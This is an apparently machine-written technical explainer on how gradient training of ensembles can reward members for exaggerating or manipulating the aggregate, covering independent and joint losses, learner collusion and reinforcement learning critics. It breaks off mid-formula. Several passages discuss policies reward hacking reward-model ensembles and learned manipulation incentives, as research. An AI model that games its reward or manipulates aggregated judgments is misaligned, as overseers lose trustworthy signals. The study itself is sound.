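# When gradient training gives ensemble members an incentive to manipulate the aggregate

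## Ensembles, aggregators and what an incentive means in gradient training

An ensemble is a group of models that work on the same task, together with a rule that turns their outputs into a single prediction or action. Each model is a member, the rule is the aggregator, and the combined output is the aggregate. Members can be neural networks, weather simulations, forecasts from separate research teams or repeated samples from one language model. Ensembles are often more accurate than their individual members because the members' errors partly cancel. If one member's estimate is too high and another's is too low, the combination can be closer to the truth than either.

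This cancelling also means that a member's most useful output can differ from its most accurate one. If one member's output is too low, the group does better when another's is too high. A training procedure that measures only the group's result could therefore push members away from their best individual answers. If members have different goals, it could also push each of them to shift the result toward its own goal. Whether this happens depends on what the procedure measures and which parameters it changes in response.

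### The common aggregators

The simplest aggregator is the mean, which hurricane forecasters use daily. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) lists a "simple consensus" for storm tracks that averages up to six models and requires at least two. One of the six, from Google DeepMind, is itself the mean of 50 runs.

A weighted mean counts some members more than others. One of the centre's consensus forecasts for storm intensity gives double weight to five of its eight models, so when all eight are available, each of those five has a weight of 2/13 and each of the others 1/13. Another derives unequal weights from a set of training forecasts, using the method in *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*.

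For influenza, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention prefers the median. It collects forecasts of hospital admissions from about 30 academic and industry teams and takes the unweighted middle value. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared this median with ensembles that weighted teams by their recent accuracy. A weighted ensemble performed best in each of three seasons, but which one did so changed from season to season and between national and state forecasts. In 2022–23, two of the weighted means had national error scores more than 3.5 times that of the unweighted median. The median's resistance to extreme values matters a good deal for ensembles whose members might distort their outputs. If the highest of five forecasts rises further, the median doesn't change, but the mean rises by a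 fifth of the increase.

Voting is useful when answers can't be averaged. Self-consistency, a common technique with language models, samples many solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent final answer. That answer can still be wrong, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines when another method should overrule it.

The last common aggregator is a sum of values. The social network X ranks posts this way, according to a report by the marketing trade outlet PPC Land (2026) when the company published its code. For each post, the system predicts the probability of 15 reactions, multiplies each probability by a weight (negative for blocks, mutes and reports) and combines the results into one score. All 15 predictions come from a single model, so this is an ensemble only in a loose sense, but the arithmetic is the same when separate members each report a value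 for each action and the aggregator picks the action with the highest total.

In a toy ensemble, three members each output a number from 0 to 10, the aggregator takes the mean, and the correct answer is 6. If the members output 3, 5 and 7, the mean is 5, which is one too low.

### Losses, gradients and the way back through an aggregator

The loss is a number that measures how badly a function's output fits the data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes training as tuning the function's parameters to make the loss as small as possible, with separate test data held back to check performance on new cases. Squared error is a common loss. In the toy ensemble, an output of 7 has a loss of (7 − 6)² = 1, and an output of 3 has a loss of (3 − 6)² = 9.

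The gradient of the loss contains one slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a short distance against its slope to reduce the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and backpropagation finds all the slopes. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates it with a chain of two links, z = 3x + 1 and then L = z². At x = 1, the forward pass gives z = 4 and a loss L of 16. The backward pass starts at the loss. The slope of L with respect to z is 2z = 8 and the slope of z with respect to x is 3, so the slope of L with respect to x is their product, 24. Decreasing x by one hundredth of that slope takes it from 1 to 0.76 and the loss from 16 to about 10.8.

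In backpropagation, an aggregator is one more step in the chain rule. If the toy ensemble's loss is computed on the mean, outputs of 3, 5 and 7 with a target of 6 give a loss of (5 − 6)² = 1, and the slope with respect to the mean is 2 × (5 − 6) = −2. The mean moves by a third of any change in one output, so each member receives a slope of −2/3, which backpropagation uses to compute the gradients for that member's own parameters. All three members receive the same slope although their errors differ, so the member at 7 is pushed further up even though it is already too high.

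Everything here turns on where the averaging sits. For M members with outputs f₁ to f_M, a correct answer y and a loss function 𝓛, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write the two basic objectives as

- independent training: (1/M) Σⱼ 𝓛(fⱼ, y)
- joint training: 𝓛((1/M) Σⱼ fⱼ, y)

Independent training minimizes the average of the members' losses, while joint training minimizes the loss of their averaged output, so the gradient reaches each member through the aggregator.

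Other aggregators pass the gradient back differently. A weighted mean multiplies it by each member's weight, and an unweighted sum passes it to every member unchanged. A median of an odd number of outputs passes all of it to the member with the middle output and none to the others. A vote gives no useful gradient, because a small change in one member's output almost always leaves the winner unchanged, except at a threshold where the winner switches abruptly. Training through a vote requires a smooth substitute or a method that learns from rewards.

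### Policies, rewards and action values

Some members choose actions instead of predicting numbers, and they are usually studied using reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or situation. After each action, the environment or the designer supplies a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

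*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the action value, written Q(s, a), as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) distinguishes values from returns because the two are easy to confuse. A return is what one run yields, and a value is a prediction of it. A sum-of-values aggregator adds the members' action values. If one member reports 2 for turning left and 5 for turning right, and another reports 4 and 3, the totals are 6 and 8, and the ensemble turns right.

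Training in this framework raises expected return, while prediction training lowers a loss. The same reasoning about what training rewards applies, with the sign reversed.

### Incentives without intentions

Here, a network has an incentive to behave in a certain way if that behaviour lowers the loss computed in training. Gradient training changes the network's parameters in the direction that lowers this loss, so the behaviour tends to become more common as training goes on. This does not require the network to have motives, and an ensemble member can respond to such an incentive without representing the other members or itself.

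Economists have found the thin meaning of "incentive" useful. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss function shapes the gradient and thereby the machine's incentives to learn, and they present their account as an "as if" model. Their main case is a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Because a missed case may do far more harm than a false alarm, they compared training on the plain loss with training on a loss that counts pneumonia cases 99 times as much. The network trained on the plain loss did better even on the weighted measure, at every stage of training in every run, provided that the researchers adjusted its predictions afterwards. They argue that the heavy weighting inflates all the predictions and leaves less to gain from telling cases apart.

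Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use a similar definition, in which an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises reward or lowers loss during training. They add that this depends on the data and the rest of the training set-up as well as the objective. They reserve the word "intent" for systems whose behaviour can be understood as the product of reasoning or planning about its effects, without making any claim about minds. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, which can also occur without one, because a network with random parameters could, very improbably, show it by chance.

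A learner can have an incentive for a behaviour without adopting it, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for the different cases. The paper studies algorithms that change the data they will later meet, such as a news recommender that drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the trained learner behaves that way.

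The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. A short-sighted training method, which ignores how recommendations change the readership, keeps this incentive hidden. Changing the method can reveal it even if the performance measure stays the same. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, an outer loop that copied the better-scoring learners sometimes revealed it. The recommender may still not act on a revealed incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another change improves its score more.

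The toy ensemble shows the same three stages. Suppose two members output 5 and the target is 6. The mean reaches the target if the third member outputs 8, so an incentive for that 8 is present for anyone who scores the group. If the third member trains only on its own error, its loss doesn't depend on the mean and the incentive stays hidden. If the loss is computed on the mean instead, the gradient reveals the incentive. The third member may still not reach 8, because the other two may also rise and bring the mean to 6 first.

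Good behaviour in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, because the model may have been too small or the training run too short to reveal it. Researchers also disagree about which of the stages should be called an incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) contrasts incentives judged from how the environment really works with incentives judged from the causal structure of the training set-up. Under the narrower, training-based definition, some influence that raises performance is an accidental side effect of optimisation rather than an incentive. The terms "present" and "revealed" can be used with either definition.

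### Exaggeration and manipulation

Exaggeration is an output more extreme than the member's best stand-alone answer, whatever the cause. Manipulation is exaggeration, or other misreporting, that moves the aggregate towards the member's own objective and away from the others', though its outputs can look identical to exaggeration that isn't manipulative.

In the toy ensemble with outputs of 9, 6 and 3 and a single loss on the mean, the mean is 6 and the loss is zero. The members at 9 and 3 both exaggerate, but nothing penalises them and no member is worse off.

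Now suppose one member has a different target from the other two. Its loss is the squared distance of the mean from 8, while the others' losses are the squared distance of the mean from 6, and both of them output 6. If the first member outputs its honest 8, the mean is 6.67. If it outputs 10, the mean is 7.33, its loss falls from 1.78 to 0.44, and the loss of each of the other two rises from 0.44 to 1.78. Following the gradient of its own loss is enough to push the first member's output above 8, which is manipulation in the sense meant here.

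"Manipulation" usually means more when the target is a person. Carroll and colleagues organise its possible meanings along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness has no obvious counterpart when one network shifts an average, and gradient training can produce that shift without intent. That leaves incentive and harm, which here means a loss to someone else.

### Two tests

We can't distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone, so we have to look at how the members are trained. A member may be trained by a loss, a reward or a score that decides which members survive. The first question is whether that quantity depends on the member's output *through the aggregate*.

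*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises a related question by drawing decision problems as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, a recommender's choice of posts affects a user's opinions, which affect the clicks the recommender is meant to maximise. An "instrumental control incentive" on a variable requires a path like this one, from the decision through the variable to the utility. In an ensemble, the path runs from a member's output through the aggregate to the member's loss.

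Designers can cut such paths by changing what the training signal covers. *MONA* (2025) applies the criterion to a method that trains an agent on each step's immediate reward plus an approval score, leaving out the rewards of later steps. This agent has a control incentive only over the state and rewards of the current step, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over every later state and reward. Without a path, the incentive can't arise from training, but the presence of a path shows only that it could. For example, when the mean of the toy ensemble already equals 6, the path exists but the gradient is zero.

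If the path exists, the members' incentives also depend on whether their objectives differ. When every member has the same loss on the aggregate, a shift that lowers one member's loss lowers everyone's, so training may reward exaggeration, but no member gains at another's expense. When the objectives differ, a shift can lower one member's loss while raising the others'.

Answering either question requires knowing what trains each member, which varies across the main arrangements as follows.

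| Arrangement | What trains the member |
|---|---|
| Alone | A loss on the member's own output |
| One loss on the aggregate | The loss of the combined output, passed back through the aggregator |
| Own targets | The distance between the combined output and the member's own target |
| Own rewards | The member's own reward from the action that the aggregator selects |
| Shared reward | One reward for the group's result, the same for every member |
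| Learned weights | A loss whose effect on the member depends on its weight, while training adjusts the weights too |
| Selection | A score by which an outer procedure keeps, copies or discards the member |

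## Independent training: no gradient from the aggregate to the member

The independent loss, (1/M) Σⱼ 𝓛(fⱼ, y), affects one member, say member k, through its slope with respect to that member's parameters θₖ. If the members have separate parameters, changing θₖ leaves every other member's loss as it was, so all the terms but one drop out:

(1/M) × 𝓛′(fₖ, y) × ∂fₖ/∂θₖ

The middle factor is how fast the loss changes with the member's output, and the last is how fast that output changes with the parameters. Neither the aggregate nor any other member's output appears. The 1/M only makes the step smaller.

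In the toy ensemble, where the target is 6, a member that outputs 4 has a loss of 4 and a slope of −4 (leaving out the 1/M), so the gradient pushes its output up towards 6. If the other two members output 5 and 9, the mean is already 6, and raising the first member's output moves the mean away from the target. If they output 8 and 9, the first member would have to drop to 1 to bring the mean to 6. The slope is −4 in both cases, and dropping to 1 would raise the member's own loss from 4 to 25.

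The aggregate contributes exactly zero to each member's gradient, so training does not push a member to compensate for the others, however large the network or long the training run.

The argument assumes that nothing else in a member's training depends on the other members. Many supposedly independent ensembles violate this assumption.

### Ensembles that train each member on its own loss

Bagging trains each member on a different random resample of the data. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, also restricts the features its trees can use. Deep ensembles train the same neural network several times from different random starting weights, with the examples in a different order. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) explains that resampling tends to hurt neural networks because each one has less data to learn from. In all three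 methods the members differ by chance, and training doesn't reward them for differing.

*TabLoRA* (Luo and Xu, 2026) describes a system for large tables of data that still uses the independent loss. The system trains on the average of its predictors' own losses and averages their outputs only at prediction time. It had the best average rank of the methods compared on 16 datasets. To save memory, however, its predictors share one large network, and each adds a small adjustment of its own.

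The shared weights receive the sum of all the predictors' slopes. A predictor at 9 pulls them down while a predictor at 4 pulls them up, so one predictor's error can change another's output. But each slope comes from a single predictor's error, and no term in the loss falls when two errors cancel, so training doesn't reward a predictor for compensating for another's error.

Shared weights can also carry information between members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested BatchEnsemble, a method in which each member multiplies the shared weights by its own factors. They held out different validation data for each member, so one member's validation data helped train the others. When the factors started at values scattered around 1, the members scored about as well on their validation data as on their training data, but much worse on the test data, which suggests that the validation data had leaked through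 the shared weights. Starting each factor randomly at +1 or −1 made the members differ far more and largely stopped the leak.

### Losses that include the other members

Some methods deliberately make a member's loss depend on other members. Jeffares and colleagues call these methods "ensemble-aware individual training" and place them between independent and joint training.

Boosting trains members in sequence, training each new one to correct the errors of those before it. In the simplest version for squared error, if the first member outputs 4 and the target is 6, the second trains on the remainder, 2, and the aggregator adds the two outputs. The second member's loss depends on the first member's output, but the first has stopped changing by then, so training can't teach it to leave an error that would help the second.

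Negative correlation learning trains the members together and penalizes each one for making errors that resemble the others'. One form of the loss for member k is

(fₖ − y)² − λ(fₖ − f̄)²

where f̄ is the mean and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term rewards distance from the mean. Take outputs of 4, 5 and 9 again, and suppose that the update treats the mean as fixed. The slope for the member at 4 is then −4 + 4λ. With λ = 0 this is the independent slope of −4, with λ = 0.5 it is −2, and with λ = 1 it vanishes, so the member can stay at 4 as long as the others make up for it. The strength of the penalty thus determines how much of the zero-gradient argument survives.

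### Settings tuned on the ensemble's score

Developers also make some training choices without gradients, such as when to stop and how strongly to penalize large weights (weight decay). They usually pick the values that give the lowest loss on held-out validation data. For an ensemble, that loss can be the average of the members' losses or the loss of their averaged prediction. Using the second lets the aggregate influence members that otherwise train alone.

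Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared the two options on four classification tasks, with ensembles of four or eight networks. For weight decay, the ensembles' test errors were as follows.

| Task | Tuned on members' average loss | Tuned on the ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical compounds (NCI1) | 19.22% | 18.47% |
| Forest cover types (Covertype) | 3.31% | 3.16% |
| Small images (CIFAR-10) | 4.09% | 4.12% |
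| News topics (AG News) | 7.55% | 7.55% |

The gains are small, and the CIFAR-10 difference is within the noise. On the news task, both criteria gave the same value. On the other three tasks, selecting by the ensemble's loss gave weaker weight decay, which leaves members freer to overfit.

Stopping times had a clearer effect. When all members stopped once the ensemble's loss no longer improved, they trained for longer than if each had stopped based on its own score, and the ensemble's error and loss were consistently lower. The members' individual losses were worse and their probabilities less reliable, although their average accuracy also rose.

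Temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident a trained network's probabilities are, provides the most telling result on exaggeration. On CIFAR-10, with 2% of the data held out, tuning a separate temperature for each member cut the members' average calibration error (the gap between their confidence and their accuracy) from 0.011 to 0.009, but raised the ensemble's from 0.009 to 0.012. Tuning one common temperature on the ensemble's loss instead raised the members' error to 0.016 and cut the ensemble's to 0.006.

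Averaging tends to lower confidence, so the likely explanation is that the ensemble does best when its members are somewhat overconfident. That would be exaggeration, and it arises without any gradient from the aggregate to the members' weights. But this effect is limited because a shared temperature makes all the members more confident or all of them less confident, so none can gain at another's expense.

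### Shared data and shared value targets

Ensembles in reinforcement learning have more ways to influence their members. The members often learn from one replay buffer, a store of past experience that all of them help to fill. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents that took turns playing one episode each and all learned from the pooled record, so each agent produced a tenth of the data it learned from. In most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated movement tasks, the individual members did worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data. Combining the ten by vote or average often, but not always, made up for the loss.

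To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches, with 90% of the data from the first agent's play and 10% from the second's. The second agent did much worse. Learning mostly from another agent's behaviour is hard, and the gap between the two agents was about as large as the one between ensemble members and single agents.

Members affect each other through the data. In principle, a member could exploit this by steering play towards situations that are easy to predict, which would lower its own later losses. The usual update can't reward this, because it treats the stored experience as fixed and computes only how the loss varies with the member's current prediction. An outer loop that copies the better-scoring learners could still reveal the incentive, as with the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues.

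The second channel is the training target. A critic, a network that estimates action values, has no correct answer to learn from, so it trains towards the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. In an ensemble, that estimate can come from the member itself or from the whole group. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and three members value the next state at 4, 5 and 9. With independent targets, they train towards 4.6, 5.5 and 9.1. If the target instead uses the group's lowest estimate, a common precaution against overestimating action values, all three train towards 4.6. If the lowest estimate then drops from 4 to 3, all three targets fall to 3.7.

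Current systems use both designs. *UACER* (2025) trains every critic towards one target computed from the combined estimate, and *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) derives targets from a quantile and a median over the group. *GEM* (2026) also fits all its members to a common target, using squared error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) shares the replay buffer but computes each critic's targets from a slowly updated copy of that critic. *Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (2022) points out that members must affect each other's targets if a method is to use the group's better estimates, so such a method can't keep them fully independent.

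This influence becomes an incentive only if a member's gradient includes its effect on the target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which computes the targets first and then fits each member to them. With the target y held fixed, the gradient of a member's squared error (Qᵢ − y)² is 2(Qᵢ − y) × ∂Qᵢ/∂θᵢ. A full derivative would also include the effect of θᵢ on y, which would reward the member for moving the target towards its current prediction. The lowest member in the example sets everyone's target, but without that extra term, training doesn't reward it for moving the target.

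Ensemble members can distort the aggregate even when they have no incentive to. Ghasemipour and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and guard against untested actions with a pessimistic value, the members' mean minus their standard deviation. With independent targets, each member's estimates pass through the chain of updates separately, and the standard deviation is subtracted at the end. Because the standard deviation can't be negative, the result is never higher than the mean. With shared targets, the standard deviation is subtracted first and then passes through the chain, where some of the multipliers can be negative and turn the penalty into a bonus, making the aggregate too optimistic. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated toy problems, not counting those where the calculation would diverge.

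### Errors that independent members share

Independent training keeps members from learning to offset one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Members with similar data and architectures tend to make similar mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. These shared mistakes matter most when something else is trained against the average.

Reward models are the best-studied case. They learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses, and developers then train the language model (the policy) to raise its score. Each reward model trains on its own loss and stays fixed afterwards, so it has no incentive to distort anything. But the policy has an incentive to find responses that the reward models overrate. An ensemble should help if its members overrate different responses.

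Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and used a much larger model's scores as the measure of true quality. With a quarter of the training labels wrong, they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses by the ensemble's mean score, and true quality eventually fell as the number of responses grew. It did not fall when they used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the mean.

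Both remedies rely on at least one member being right. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and found errors that all the members shared. Policies trained against an ensemble wrote about half of their assistant replies as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data, and their summaries doubled in length. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, but the shared habits remained. On one summarization task, the summaries that the pretraining ensembles picked beat the original model's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single reward models.

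More recent theory separates what averaging can remove from what it can't. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking. But more runs can average out only what varies between runs. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the remainder into a formula. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

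J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests with real models, four judges were worth only about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

Disagreement between the judges can't reveal the shared part of their errors. If every judge overrates a response by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and the judges were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so finding the error requires outside evidence, such as answers that someone can check.

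Ensembles still helped in their experiments. On school mathematics problems with up to 32 candidate answers, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge, and they overstated the chosen answer's quality by less. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the size of this gain may not carry over to stronger models. No other way of combining the five judges, including taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, picked correct answers reliably more often than the plain mean.

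## Joint training: what one loss on the aggregate asks of each member

Joint training, unlike independent training, passes the gradient of the aggregate's loss back to each member. The effect is easiest to see with squared error and an unweighted mean, where the algebra is short and exact.

### Average member loss minus spread

A member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the correct answer:

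fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, 2(fⱼ − f̄)(f̄ − y). Distances from a mean add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish when we average over the members. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σⱼ (fⱼ − y)² − (1/M) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²

The left side is the aggregate's loss. The right side is the average member loss minus the spread, which measures how far the members' outputs lie from the aggregate. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* for any weighted mean whose weights are positive and sum to one. They called the spread "ambiguity", and later papers often call it diversity. When the members of the toy ensemble output 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 6, their losses are 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67. Subtracting the spread around the mean of 5, which is 2.67, leaves the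 aggregate's loss of 1.

Spread can't be negative, so the mean's error is never larger than the members' average error. Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that members ought to disagree, and that more disagreement helps as long as the members' own errors don't grow with it. They trained their own networks separately, holding out different examples for each.

A loss on the aggregate doesn't impose that condition. If two members move from 6 and 6 to 2 and 10, the spread rises from 0 to 16, but the average member loss also rises by 16. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, traced this to a term that appears in both halves of the identity and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. They concluded that maximising spread alone will also change the other parts of the error.

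Jeffares and colleagues prove that the identity extends from squared error to any twice-differentiable loss. The gap between average member loss and aggregate loss is still a spread around the aggregate, but with the squared distances weighted by the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves upward everywhere, the gap is never negative.

### The gradient of a blended loss

The two kinds of training are the ends of a scale. A blended loss gives the aggregate's loss a weight β, the joint share, and the average member loss the remaining weight:

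(1 − β) × average member loss + β × aggregate loss

By the identity above, this equals the average member loss minus β times the spread. A β of 0 is independent training and a β of 1 is joint training. For squared error, the slope with respect to member j's output is

(2/M) × [(1 − β)(fⱼ − y) + β(f̄ − y)]

The member's own error has weight 1 − β and the aggregate's error has weight β. When the two errors have opposite signs, β determines which way the member moves.

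Brown and colleagues give an example with five members and a target of 4, in which one member outputs 8 and the mean is 3. The member's error is +4 and the mean's is −1, so the bracket equals 4 − 5β, which changes sign at β = 0.8. At β = 0.64 the bracket is 0.8, and a gradient step lowers the member's output towards 4, although this pulls the mean further below the target. At β = 0.96 it is −0.8, and the step raises the member's output even though it is already twice the target.

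Negative correlation learning has the same gradient up to a constant factor. Its inventors assumed that the mean stays fixed when one output changes, but then used a rule that holds only if the mean moves. Brown and colleagues showed that this inconsistency added the missing terms of the joint gradient, so the method's penalty strength λ is the same parameter as β.

### Shifts that cancel cost nothing

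At β = 1 the member's own error drops out, and the loss has the same slope, (2/M)(f̄ − y), with respect to every member's output. The networks still change differently because each uses this slope to update its own parameters. They share one loss, so no member can lower its loss by raising another's. Joint training can therefore produce exaggeration but not manipulation.

The joint loss depends only on the mean of the members' outputs. If the target is 6, two members have zero loss whether they output 6 and 6, 2 and 10, or −94 and 106. Jeffares and colleagues write each output as a common prediction plus a shift specific to that member. If the common prediction is right, the loss in independent training is lowest only when every shift is zero, whereas the joint loss is lowest whenever the shifts average to zero, however large they are.

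A loss on the aggregate neither penalizes nor rewards spread among the members' outputs. Suppose the toy ensemble starts at 3, 5 and 7 and its outputs can move freely. Because the loss has the same slope for each output, training raises all three by 1, to 4, 6 and 8, and stops there with a loss of zero. The spread is 2.67 before and after. Any growth in the spread has to come from another source, such as networks that respond to the same slope at different speeds, or noise from training on small batches. If the outputs do drift apart, the loss does not pull them back together.

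Jeffares and colleagues describe the drift more strongly. They say the spread term gives joint training a second objective, which members can satisfy by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, and they call this learner collusion. Their experiments do find very large spreads near β = 1. But a cancelling shift earns no net reward, because it raises the average member loss by exactly as much as it raises the spread. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive to compensate for a wrong mean is present and the gradient reveals it, but there is no incentive to shift apart around a correct mean.

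Any β below 1 penalizes shifts that cancel each other out. For two members at 2 and 10 and a target of 6, the penalty and the pull back towards the target are as follows.

| β | Blended loss at 6 and 6 | Blended loss at 2 and 10 | Slope for the member at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The pull can be very weak. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) calculated that the blended loss, around its optimum, curves only 1 − β times as sharply along cancelling shifts as along a shift that all members share. At β = 0.99, gradient descent therefore removes a shared error about 100 times faster than a cancelling one. They suggest that this may make ordinary gradient methods perform poorly when β is this close to 1.

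### Below β = 1: training towards a displaced target

For any β below 1, the slope can be rewritten as

(2/M)(1 − β)(fⱼ − ỹ), where ỹ = y + [β/(1 − β)] × (y − f̄)

This is the slope of independent training, scaled down, with the correct answer y replaced by a shifted target ỹ. The shift is the aggregate's shortfall multiplied by β/(1 − β). If the correct answer is 6 and the mean is 5, the shortfall is 1. At β = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so the update steers every member towards 10. The target would be 7 at β = 0.5 and 105 at β = 0.99.

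Training therefore pushes up a member that already outputs 7, although its own best answer is 6. The member won't get to 10, because the displaced target moves with the mean and returns to 6 when the mean reaches 6. If the outputs start at 3, 5 and 7 and move freely in very small steps, the highest member climbs to about 7.27 and then falls back towards 6. The exaggeration is temporary in this case, but it can last on examples that the networks together can't fit, because the aggregate's error never reaches zero and so neither does the displacement.

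Jeffares and colleagues derive a similar equivalence with a smaller displacement. Their multiplier α satisfies β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)², so β = 0.8 gives a target of about 7.24 instead of 10. The target of 10 describes a single update with the mean held fixed, whereas their derivation also differentiates the target, which depends on the members' outputs. Both displacements grow without limit as β approaches 1, and Jeffares and colleagues suggest that this may explain why spread rises so abruptly there.

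*Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) defines a related quantity, the "complementary prediction", as the output that would make the mean exactly right if only that member changed. For the toy ensemble at 3, 5 and 7, the complementary predictions are 6, 8 and 10 respectively, so the member at 7, which is already too high, would have to become the most extreme. If all three moved at once, the mean would jump to 8 and overshoot the target by 2. A change that corrects the mean when the other members stay fixed can miss the target when they all move, which also explains a disagreement about how large β may be.

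### Above β = 1: exaggeration without limit

Disagreement can help an ensemble, but giving spread a weight β above 1 can leave the loss with no lower bound. Suppose two members predict 6 − d and 6 + d, and the target is 6. Their mean is correct, the average member loss and the spread are both d², and the blended loss is (1 − β)d². With β = 1.1 this is −0.1d², which is −1.6 when d is 4 and −1,000 when d is 100. Moving the members further apart always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing them apart.

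Jeffares and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 5.1. If β is above 1 and the loss is continuous and can grow without limit as an output gets worse, then the blended loss has no lower bound. Their proof for unrestricted outputs uses the same construction, in which two members' outputs move without limit in opposite directions while the mean stays the same.

Probabilities are bounded, so the proof for classifiers lets one member's probability for the correct answer fall towards zero while the others predict well. That member's logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) grows without limit, but the averaged probability stays well above zero, so the aggregate's loss remains finite. When β exceeds 1, the average member loss has a negative weight, so the blended loss falls without limit. The theorem doesn't cover losses with a ceiling, such as squared error on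 probabilities. With those losses, a β above 1 still favours exaggeration, but only up to the limit set by the ceiling.

Earlier work had allowed higher values. Brown and colleagues derived a limit of M/(M − 1), or 1.5 for three members, by asking whether the loss still curves upward when a single output changes. They acknowledged that a tighter limit might exist and left open whether the limit of 1 could be strictly proved. In their experiments on three datasets, the value at which the networks' weights diverged approached 1 as the ensembles grew. Zou also required that an update reduce the aggregate's error, which gives a limit of 1.25 for three members.

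Both derivations vary one member at a time, but the loss can fall without bound when two members move apart simultaneously. With three members, β = 1.1 satisfies both limits, yet the loss is unbounded below.

### Averaging logits

In an ensemble of classifiers, each member produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The aggregator can average the members' logits and apply softmax once, or it can average the members' probabilities.

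Webb and colleagues average logits because this gives the distribution closest to the members' distributions in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss decomposition still holds, where the spread is now the average divergence between the aggregate and the members. The slope is still proportional to (1 − β) times the member's own error plus β times the aggregate's, where an error is now the predicted probability minus the label (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others).

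At β = 1, shifts in the members' logits that cancel out therefore also leave the loss unchanged. Suppose there are two classes and two members, and each member gives the correct class a logit 2 higher than the wrong one. The aggregate then gives the correct class a probability of 0.88. This probability stays the same if one member's logit for the correct class is 12 higher than for the wrong one and the other member's is 8 lower, although the second member alone would give the correct class a probability of only 0.0003.

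A small change in where the averaging happens can turn joint training into independent training. Webb and colleagues examined a system called coupled ensembles, whose developers had reported good results from several forms of joint training. One of these averaged the logarithms of the members' probabilities and passed the result to the loss without rescaling it into a proper distribution. The loss of that average equals the average of the members' losses, so the members were in fact trained independently. The same was true of a second method, which averaged the losses directly.

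### Averaging probabilities, and responsibility

When the aggregator averages probabilities, the members no longer receive the same slope. Let pⱼ be the probability that member j gives to the correct answer. The joint loss is −log of the mean of these probabilities, and its slope with respect to the member's logit for the correct class is

−rⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where rⱼ = pⱼ / (p₁ + p₂ + ⋯ + p_M)

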